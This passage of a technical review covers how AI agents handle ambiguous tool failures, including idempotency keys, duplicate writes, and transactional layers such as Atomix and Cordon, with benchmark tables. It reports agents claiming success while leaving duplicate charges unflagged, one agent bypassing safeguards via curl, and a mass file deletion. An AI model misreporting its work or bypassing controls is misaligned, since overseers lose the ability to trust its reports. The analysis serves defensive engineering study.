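in every situation that fits the evidence, the original has ended without an effect.

The table applies the rule to an empty read-back that may be out of date. It gives the final number of bookings:

| Next step | The original never ran | The original lands later | The room is booked, but the records lag |
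|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A retry with a different key sometimes ends well, but the agent had no reason to expect that. RetryBench therefore scores the agent's decision separately from the outcome.

The proof depends on guarantees that a real service may not fully provide. One is that the service reserves a request's key as soon as the request arrives. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated a service that checks a new key only against those of finished requests. The original request passes this check and then stalls. The retry also passes, because the original hasn't finished, and produces an effect. The original then finishes without another check and produces a second effect.

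Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way to handle such requests. If a repeat arrives while the original is still running, the service should return error 409, and the client can retry later with the same key. If the key arrives with different contents, the service should return 422. In the October version, which is still a draft, they warn that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will honour a key.

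Services must also keep keys for longer than a request can be delayed. The first version of Stripe's payment API may discard a key after 24 hours, according to the company's documentation page *Idempotent requests*. A later request with that key then counts as new. Chargebee's page of the same name gives a window of only 30 minutes for its subscription billing service. One of LIMBO's faults delays a request by up to two hours, and a delay that long would outlast Chargebee's window.

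Preventing a duplicate action doesn't guarantee that the action happens at all. The same Stripe API saves the first response under a key, even if it is a server error, and returns it to every retry with that key. This protects the customer from a double charge, but repeating the request won't complete a charge that failed. The second version of Stripe's API tries to finish the failed work instead.

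The agent has to use the same key each time it attempts a write. When Li offered keys on every write, agents retried with the original key after 432 late commits and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times it duplicated the write.

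Models can also pick the wrong key from their context. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. It retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models always chose correctly.

An action layer can avoid these mistakes by creating one key for each intended action, saving it before the first attempt and replacing any other key the model writes. It shouldn't recalculate the key for each attempt. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' formula includes the approximate time, so recalculating the key later could produce a different one for the same booking.

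### Which faults cause duplicates

The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate, in percent. The first column of results pools six frontier models, and the second gives two weaker ones, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini:

| Fault | What the agent sees | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Timeout | 0.5 | 18 |
| Write succeeds despite a server error | HTTP 500 | 8 | 47 |
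| Late commit, 90 seconds after sending | Timeout | 56 | about 70 |
| Redelivery | Success | 74 | 75 |

When a write completes but its reply is lost, frontier models nearly always read back and find the completed write. Agents also completed the task in 99% of episodes where the write had never run, so they weren't simply avoiding retries.

This skill may not carry over to every setting. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also gave agents ambiguous replies. Each task with such replies had two versions, and repeating the call was right in one and wrong in the other. The two strongest agents reached the goal in 11 of 12 tasks without ambiguous replies, but in only 11 and 12 of 24 runs with them. An agent that did the same thing in both versions would score near one half, though the scores alone can't confirm that these agents did this.

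When writes committed late, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. In one published run, a request to post on LinkedIn timed out. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list of posts, found nothing, posted again and reported that the task was complete. The original post then appeared as well. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked the operator instead of posting again, so there was only one post.

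Every frontier model had a rate of 74% or 75% for redelivery. The agent sees an ordinary success and has nothing to react to, so the rate probably reflects how many of the tested writes lacked protection and would change with a different selection of tools.

Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor, using Shapley values, a method for dividing a total among several contributors:

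| Factor | Faults that an immediate read-back can settle (%) | Late commits and redelivery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53 | 8 |
| Tool's contract | 30 | 81 |
| Type of fault | 18 | 10 |

In a separate comparison, the harness accounted for 3% and 0%. The three agent programs and the simple loop had overall duplicate rates of 26% to 30%.

Li planned a single analysis of all these faults and split it only after seeing the data. The planned analysis attributed 36% to the contract and 9% to the model. The split makes sense given the proofs, but the exact shares depend on the tools in the test. For example, if none of the services had accepted keys, differences in key support could not have explained anything.

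### When no read-back exists

Frontier models duplicated 28% of the unprotected writes they could check against up-to-date records, and 31% of those they could check against delayed records. These figures cover lost replies, misleading errors, late commits and partial batches. The models duplicated only 13% of the writes they could not check at all.

This appears to have happened because agents trusted an empty read-back. They asked the operator in 87% of episodes when they had no list to check, but when they had one, they usually checked it, found nothing and retried. Asking also gave a late request time to go through, because the operator took 15 minutes to answer.

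The comparison uses only one social platform, which has no list, and LIMBO's operator always tells the truth. Removing read-backs on this evidence would be a mistake, because they let agents recover from lost replies. A better remedy is for the tool to return "not found yet" with the time up to which its records are complete. Li recommends that providers document the lag in their records and the longest time a request can remain in progress. When Li removed all mention of lags from the tool descriptions, duplicates in a matched set of episodes rose from 22% to 34%.

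A safety layer can create the same false confidence. Li tested a guard that attached keys where possible, read back before a retry and told the model that it would do so. With the guard, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. Like the model's own read-back, the guard's couldn't detect a request still in progress.

Silent retries, which many software libraries make automatically when a request fails, did more harm. Adding them reduced the share of episodes in which the action was completed exactly once from 72% to 50%, because the library repeated the write before the model could check.

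### Adding keys or waiting

Li then changed the tools so that every write that creates something new accepted a key, and left the models alone. These are the duplicate rates for four models, in percent:

| Fault | Original tools | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9 | 4 |
| Misleading HTTP 500 | 21 | 6 |
| Half-finished batch | 25 | 0 |
| Late commit | 61 | 9 |
| Redelivery | 74 | 7 |

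Agents attached a key in 98% of these episodes without help from the harness, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When the guard also attached keys automatically, agents completed the action exactly once in 99% of episodes.

Waiting can work as well if the delay is short and predictable. In the next experiment, the action layer held back each retry for a set time and then read the records. Requests landed either after 90 seconds or after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. Each cell gives the share of episodes completed exactly once and the average simulated length of an episode:

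| Method | 90-second delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

With a known 90-second delay, a two-minute wait did slightly better than keys, because some retries still lacked the original key. With random delays, even an hour's wait left 16% of episodes with a duplicate. Li chose the delay distribution, and waiting would be more attractive with a provider whose delays were shorter. A five-minute pause before retrying could be reasonable for a hotel booking but would be too long for a customer at a shop counter.

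### What the agents reported and how they read the instruction

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that produced a duplicate. In 80% of the 1,279, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Not all of these reports show carelessness. Redelivery probably accounts for close to half of the episodes, and an agent that receives an ordinary success has no reason to doubt it. After a timeout, though, the agent has been warned and could list the write as uncertain. The action layer could add that entry itself, since it records every timeout.

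The wording of the task also affects how often agents duplicate actions. Removing LIMBO's request to perform each action exactly once raised the duplicate rate from 58% to 71% for late commits, and from 12% to 22% for faults that agents can resolve by reading back the state. Weaker models accounted for most of the second increase.

But some agents take such a request too literally. In Retinraj's experiment, two OpenAI models had to complete a write that had timed out without running. With the original instructions, they succeeded in 39 of 576 episodes, mostly because they never sent the write again. They succeeded in all 576 when the instructions explained that "exactly one" referred to final effects, not attempts, and gave a procedure for checking and retrying. In a follow-up, the definition alone was enough in 276 of 288 episodes. An instruction to act "exactly once" should therefore specify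 whether "once" refers to effects or attempts.

### Separating recovery from ordinary ability

An agent may fail after a lost reply simply because it couldn't do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Their main measure is

P(success with the fault | success without it).

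The October study used 12 test workflows, such as renewing a subscription and making a wire transfer. Agents succeeded in 83.5% of normal runs. When they succeeded in the normal run of a pair, they also succeeded in the matching run with a lost reply 46.7% of the time.

The two main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are very small by current standards. The harness also handled errors by a fixed rule. In one of its three versions, it resent any failed call up to three times, which caused duplicates in 53.3% of runs. This rate reflects the danger of blind retries more than the models' judgement.

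An extension with stronger models supports that reading. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicates in 65.6% of runs with blind retries. In LIMBO, where it could decide whether to retry, its duplicate rate was 14% across lost replies, misleading errors and partial batches. The tasks differ, but a loop that resends calls automatically gives a model little opportunity to be cautious.

Only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised keys, so keys raised the recovery rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together only from 21.5% to 33.2%. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise keys, the rate reached 97.2%, with no duplicates. They derived each key from the task, the tool and its arguments, so two deliberate, identical bookings within a task would have counted as one.

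UndoBench also varied when the fault occurred, using four workflows whose changes have several parts. About 77% of otherwise successful runs recovered when the fault came before any change. When it came halfway through, none recovered with blind retries or keys, and 26% recovered with checking first, all in one workflow. A key stops a call from running twice, but a half-finished change may need further actions to complete or compensate for it.

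### Choosing a next step from the evidence

An agent that doesn't know whether a write took effect may be able to check it, wait, retry, work on another part of the task or ask for help. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that chooses among these options. The planner keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence and deletes those that a new observation rules out. It allows an action only if that action would cause no new violation in any remaining situation, however unlikely.

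The planner uses the same list to decide whether to certify the task as complete. It does so only if the goal holds in every remaining situation and no request still in progress could undo it. An agent can therefore complete a task without being able to certify it, for instance when the service offers no way to look up the result.

The main experiment tested whether the planner's advice helps a language model. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, each faced 29 situations twice, which made 58 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same evidence and a safety check that blocked forbidden actions, but only one included the planner's recommended next step. The models reached 30 certified completions with the advice and 9 without it. The check rejected 123 unsafe proposals with the advice and 317 without it.

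This isolates the value of a concrete recommendation, but not of the planner's search. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler methods each certified completion in 28 of 37 situations. One of the simpler methods, a fixed set of rules, took 0.14 seconds in total to choose its actions, compared with 9.5 seconds for the planner. The 29 situations came from these 37, so the rules must have completed at least 20 of them, while each model with advice completed 15. The models were limited to eight proposals and the rules had a much looser limit, but the comparison still suggests using code for recoveries that code can fully describe.

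Zhu and colleagues gave the planner a complete list of possible outcomes for each call, including future retries and their delays. A real hotel rarely documents this much, and an outcome missing from the list could make a certificate wrong.

### From simulated faults to real services

All of these experiments used simulated services, and the researchers chose how often each fault occurred. LIMBO's 56% is the chance of a duplicate once a late commit has happened, not the share of real calls that end in one. The number of duplicates per call in practice would be roughly

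Σ p(f) · d(f), summed over the kinds of fault f,

where *p*(*f*) is how often a fault occurs and *d*(*f*) is how often it leads to a duplicate. LIMBO estimates only *d*. If lost replies were a hundred times as common as late commits, the two would cause about equal numbers of duplicates for frontier models. A company could estimate *p* for its own tools by comparing its timeouts with the provider's records a day later.

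Many providers offer no keys, and an action layer can't add them for the provider. Even when Li gave a recovery program perfect knowledge of requests in progress, the program achieved exactly-once completion in only 87% of episodes with the original tools. Redelivery caused nearly all of the remaining duplicates.

Sometimes the developer can choose a safer operation instead. "Set the guest for room 12 on 14 March to R. Osei" has the same result however often it runs, unlike "add a booking". In LIMBO, frontier models produced no duplicates with operations of the first kind. If the hotel only lets clients add bookings, then after a timeout the action layer should block further bookings for that guest and night until a person or a sufficiently late read-back establishes whether the booking was made. It would also have to count the bookings after an apparent success to catch redelivery.

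## Atomix: deciding when effects become permanent

Even if an agent makes every call exactly once, the failure of one call can leave it with unwanted effects from related calls. Suppose it has to reserve a hotel room, a flight and a rental car for R. Osei, then email the itinerary to Osei's employer. The hotel confirms, but the flight is full. The room is now useless, and if the agent has already sent the email, the employer has a false itinerary.

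*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with an action layer that separates running a call from accepting its effect as permanent. If the flight booking fails, the layer can still cancel the room and hold back the email.

### Sagas and the email they can't recall

A database groups changes into a transaction, in which either all of them take effect or none do. This works because the database controls all the data. The hotel and the airline keep separate records, and neither would lock its rooms or seats for minutes while a language model works out its next step.

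In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long-running work. A saga splits the work into small transactions T₁ to Tₙ. Each takes effect immediately and has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order, in the notation of Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*:

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

If the agent books the hotel, then the flight, then the car, a failed flight booking triggers only the hotel's cancellation. A failed car booking triggers cancellation of the flight and then the hotel. Cancellations run in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, a parking space added to a hotel booking may have to be cancelled before the booking itself.

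No compensation can unsend the email. The agent can send a correction, but the employer may already have acted on the first message. If the steps are fixed in advance, putting the email last is often enough. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, and it may have several irreversible steps or try alternative plans in parallel.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for people to judge the results of a language-model agent's actions afterwards instead of approving every action beforehand. This is safe only if the user can undo an action or limit its damage. GoEX could, for instance, save a copy of an email before deleting it. For actions that can't be undone, a user could restrict the agent's permissions, such as by letting it read email but not send any. The agent then couldn't send the false itinerary, but it couldn't send the correct one either.

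### The commit rule

Atomix delays the email instead, an example of staging (unrelated to the staging environments that developers use for tests). A transaction in Atomix is the smallest group of actions that must succeed or fail together, here the three reservations and the email. It goes through four steps:

1. **Record.** The agent calls its tools as usual. An adapter, a short piece of code for each tool, records which resources each call reads or changes.
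2. **Seal.** Once no calls are outstanding, the orchestrator, the part of the harness that coordinates the agents, closes the record. If a tool later produces another read or effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. **Wait.** Atomix holds the transaction until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. **Settle.** Atomix commits the transaction, which makes its effects final, or aborts it.

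The model only chooses the tool calls. Code handles everything else.

For the third step, Atomix gives transactions increasing numbers, called epochs, and keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource. Let R(T) be the set of resources that transaction T read or changed, and e(T) the highest epoch in its record. Then

T may commit only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T).

The orchestrator raises frontier(r) to *e* only after every transaction with an epoch below *e* that touches *r* has committed or aborted.

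Suppose two agents are working on R. Osei's hotel reservation, B-7781. Transaction 7 is moving it from 14 to 15 March, and transaction 8 is emailing the date to the employer:

| Event | Frontier of B-7781 | Can transaction 8 pass the frontier test? |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction 8 reads "14 March", queues its email and seals | 7 | No, because 7 < 8 |
| Transaction 7 changes the date to 15 March and seals | 7 | No |
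| Transaction 7 commits, because 7 ≥ 7 | 7 | No |
| The orchestrator raises the frontier | 8 | Yes, because 8 ≥ 8 |

A third transaction on another reservation wouldn't have to wait, because that reservation has its own frontier. But if the agent behind transaction 7 hangs, transaction 8 is stuck until the orchestrator times out that agent.

Waiting has put the two transactions in order, but the queued email still gives the wrong date.

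### Facts that change after the check

A precondition is stale if it was true when the agent checked it but is false when the call runs. Security researchers call the interval between the check and the call the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A check gives full protection only if nothing can change its result before the call runs. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) also applies this requirement to agents.

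Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 agent tasks involving banking, Slack, travel and office work. In 56 of them, the correct sequence of calls included one that read something and a later one that relied on it staying the same. These are tasks where an error could occur, whether or not one did.

They tested three defences using GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's prompt reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 14% of the vulnerable plans. The third defence fused two calls into one tool, so the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

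Together, the defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, and may include only the gaps that the monitor detected. Even 0.07 seconds is long enough for another guest to take the last room. The hotel can close the gap completely by checking availability and booking the room in a single operation.

The gap can also occur within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after a browser agent chooses what to click but before it clicks.

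Atomix deals with stale facts by giving each resource a version number, which goes up when a transaction that changed the resource commits. When a transaction reads a resource, Atomix records the version. Before committing, it checks whether

current version(r) = version(r) when T read it

for every resource *r* that T read. If transaction 8 read version 3 of the reservation and transaction 7's commit created version 4, the test fails. Atomix discards the email and schedules a retry, in which the agent reads "15 March".

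The check appears to have a gap, although Mohammadi and colleagues write that Atomix prevents one transaction from relying on another's unfinished changes. Suppose transaction 7 changes the date at the hotel to 15 March, transaction 8 reads the new date, and transaction 7 then aborts and changes the date back. In the printed algorithm, the version goes up only on a commit, so transaction 8 would pass the check and send the wrong date. Raising the version after a compensation as well would fix this.

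### When several agents share a system

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a stale read on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. One agent had to repair every service that was running a faulty software image, and another had to create a trial copy of one service. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read that service's image before the first had repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy was set up with the faulty image. It wasn't running yet, so the mistake would have stayed hidden until the next release sent users to it.

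This kind of conflict couldn't have happened if either agent had finished before the other started. Dividing the services between the agents wouldn't have helped, because they never wrote to the same one. *Position* (2026), which argues for more work on such conflicts, also describes the "lost update", in which one agent silently overwrites another's change.

On ten workloads with conflicts, uncoordinated agents passed only 13% of trials. Standard database remedies were safer but slow. Locking the shared resources made the agents just 4% faster than working one at a time, because they often blocked each other. Restarting a whole task after a conflict made them 7% slower than working one at a time and used 83% more tokens.

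That second result may also apply to Atomix, which aborts and retries too. Atomix limits the wasted work by keeping transactions short, usually one phase of reading, planning and writing. CoAgent instead notifies the affected agent of what changed and lets it repair only the actions that depended on the old value. This was 1.4 times as fast as running agents one at a time, and correctness stayed within 5% of that baseline. But CoAgent relies on the model to judge whether a change matters, and DeepSeek V4 Flash got this wrong in 5% of trials.

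### What happens to each kind of effect

Atomix treats effects differently depending on whether it can delay or reverse them:

| Class | Example | During the task | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Hotel, flight or car reservation | Runs at once and returns the real reply | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | Saving the itinerary in a local file | Held back, with a notice to the agent | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the change |
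| Irreversible | Emailing the employer | Held back, with the reply "queued" | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards the email |

When the flight fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the email. If the hotel charges a cancellation fee, Atomix labels the outcome "unresolved" so a person can follow up.

The hotel and anyone who uses its system can see the reservation before the transaction commits. If the hotel automatically emails its guests, R. Osei will receive a confirmation for the room even if Atomix cancels the reservation a minute later. Atomix can hold back only the messages that go through its own adapters.

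A commit can also fail partway. If a transaction contains an email and a bank transfer, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the email goes out and the transfer then fails repeatedly, Atomix stops and reports a "partial commit". Preventing this would require the email and payment services to support a shared commit procedure, which ordinary services don't.

### Results

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 on customer-service tasks from τ-bench's online shop. The harness made each tool call fail with a fixed probability. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unrepaired effects. These are the success rates in percent:

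| Method | No faults | 10% faults | 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60 | 73 | 57 |
| Checkpoint replay | 60 | 63 | 53 |
| Saga compensation | 60 | 37 | 7 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| Locks with rollback | 60 | 33 | 3 |
| Atomix without frontiers | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Recheck before writing | 60 | 23 | 7 |
| No transactions | 50 | 27 | 0 |

Checkpoint replay saves the program's state and, after a failure, reruns the program from that state. In try-confirm-cancel, a tool makes a tentative change, which the program later confirms or cancels.

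If each call has a 30% chance of a fault, a task with ten calls has a 3% chance of avoiding every fault. The scores of 0 to 7% therefore suggest that six of the seven alternatives almost never recovered. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote simplified versions of all the methods for their own harness, so a mature commercial product might do better.

Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks and checkpoint replay completed 16, which is a statistical tie. A larger test with 114 runs and 10% faults also found no significant difference (59% and 54%). The two methods performed about equally on WebArena's web tasks with GPT-5 and on OSWorld's desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are old by December 2026 standards.

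Atomix's advantage over the other methods depends on how the faults occur. When faults came in bursts, at about the same overall rate as in the 10% test, the agent without transactions succeeded in 60% of tasks and Atomix in 67%.

The faults that favoured Atomix also differed between tests. On τ-bench, Atomix beat sagas by 63% to 43% when calls took effect but their replies failed, and did no better than the other methods when calls arrived twice. In a synthetic test with the same 10% fault rate, sagas matched Atomix on failed replies, but Atomix led by 100% to 60% on duplicate calls.

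Tests of irreversible sends separate Atomix from checkpoint replay more clearly. In each of 500 trials, something happened that should have stopped an email:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |

All six methods also delivered 500 out of 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything.

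The 500 trials cover only five reasons to stop, with 100 trials of each: a failed tool, a rejected alternative plan, a stale read, a veto and a timeout. For any one reason, each method sent the email either every time or never, so the trials are better understood as five scenarios than as 500 independent pieces of evidence. They show that the layer can hold an email back when it has a signal to stop, which two older methods can also do. Atomix's advantage over those two is less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with 30 to 50.

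A final synthetic test combined faults, conflicting agents and an irreversible confirmation. At a 30% fault rate, Atomix had clean results in 65% of runs, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay and 24% for sagas. Three other methods scored 62% or 63%, statistically indistinguishable from Atomix. One of them locked the whole workflow, which made agents wait about a tenth of a second for the lock. That delay hardly matters for an agent booking travel, but it grows with the number of agents and the model's reasoning time.

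### Checking the whole task before releasing anything

The commit rule governs the order of work but doesn't check whether the work makes sense. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all of them. After they added a custom test before the commit, it rejected all 22. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) includes such a test in its definition of a commit, which must satisfy the transaction's preconditions and postconditions.

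*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this test. It treats the user's whole task as one transaction. Cordon puts file changes in a shadow copy, and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results contributed to which later actions. Before releasing anything, it checks the combined record against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policies.

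In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each call looks reasonable, and the message may not contain the key in a form a filter recognises. Cordon can still trace the message back to the secret and block it.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, the agent carried out the forbidden effect in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, noticed 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon's rules specifically address the five kinds of risk in these workflows, such as leaking secrets and deleting many files, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles other risks. On harmless tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on τ-bench).

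Cordon runs commands on a copy and examines what they changed, and one of its rules blocks a transaction that deletes too many files. This might have prevented the deletion of 48,218 files in September.

### Who chooses the compensation?

Any system that repairs effects must match `book_flight` with the call that reverses it, `cancel_flight`, and pass that call the right booking number. SagaLLM lets a language model choose the reversing call and its arguments while planning the task. It then records which steps depend on which others, so it can determine what to reverse after a failure.

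Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, move more of this into code. Their program, RAC, logs every tool call. After a failure it retries, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally reverses the completed calls in order. Developers can specify the compensation in the agent's settings or in an extra annotation on an MCP tool:

```json
"annotations": {"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"}
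```

If neither exists, RAC has a model choose the compensation. RAC therefore differs only partly from SagaLLM, and even less in the experiments, where a model chose RAC's compensations unless stated otherwise.

One test required an agent to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC correctly cancelled the first two bookings in two of three runs, SagaLLM did so in one, and an ordinary ReAct agent did so in none. With GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs. Perera and colleagues also removed SagaLLM's usual limits on another task that couldn't succeed, and it got stuck replanning and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, which may have affected its results.

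These tests suggest that following a log works better than repeatedly rewriting a plan, but they don't show that developers choose compensations better than models do. In the two tasks with unannounced failures that compared hand-written and model-chosen compensations, RAC succeeded in every run with both kinds.

Written compensations are still easier to review. If the model chooses the wrong one, the mistake might go unnoticed until something fails and the agent cancels the wrong booking. RAC also assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. This avoids pointless errors for harmless tools, but it would also treat sending an email as harmless.

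### Where the guarantees can fail

Atomix protects only the resources whose changes pass through it. An agent with a shell can bypass the adapters, as the PocketOS agent did by calling Railway through `curl`. A receptionist who changes R. Osei's reservation also bypasses them, so Atomix's version number stays the same and the stale-read test still passes. To catch outside changes like this, the adapter has to read the hotel's records again just before the commit, or the hotel has to reject requests based on an old version.

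The adapters must also describe each call correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced deliberate mistakes and ran 200 trials of each:

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | No errors, but possibly more waiting |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Gives an irreversible effect the wrong class | 17 effects released wrongly |
| Omits a compensation | 35 effects left in place, with an alert |

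A developer who is unsure should therefore list extra resources and hold effects back. The adapter can use a call's arguments to choose the class, so it could run a flexible hotel booking immediately but hold a non-refundable one.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a compensation is also a tool call, with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The hotel's cancellation service may be down when Atomix calls it. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at a rate of 30%, 43 of 600 transactions left effects unrepaired. Atomix labelled all 43 correctly, which at least gives a person a list of transactions to check. A provider can make repair more dependable, for example by delaying deletions, as Railway now does.

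Lost replies are harder to handle because Atomix records a reservation after the hotel's reply arrives. If the reply is lost, Atomix may not have the booking number it needs to cancel the reservation. It can safely repeat the request to get the number, but only if the hotel supports idempotency keys.

Finally, the agent has to be able to continue after the reply "queued". For an itinerary email this is easy, because no later step depends on it. But suppose the agent emails the hotel to ask for a late arrival and needs the answer before it books the flight. Atomix won't send the email until the transaction commits, and the transaction can't commit until the agent has finished, so the agent gets stuck waiting for an answer. The developer has to put the email in a separate transaction and accept that it can't be unsent if a later step fails.

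Lyu and colleagues raise a similar objection to holding back changes to a live system, because an agent debugging a cluster has to see what its last command did. Atomix avoids much of this problem by running reversible calls immediately. Cordon holds back all external actions, which it defines to include API calls, so an agent might not learn that the flight was full until after it had planned the rest of the trip.

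A model may also treat "queued" as "sent" and tell the user that the employer has the itinerary. The Atomix experiments don't measure how often this happens. Atomix reports whether each transaction committed or aborted, so the harness can wait for that result before letting the agent write its final message.
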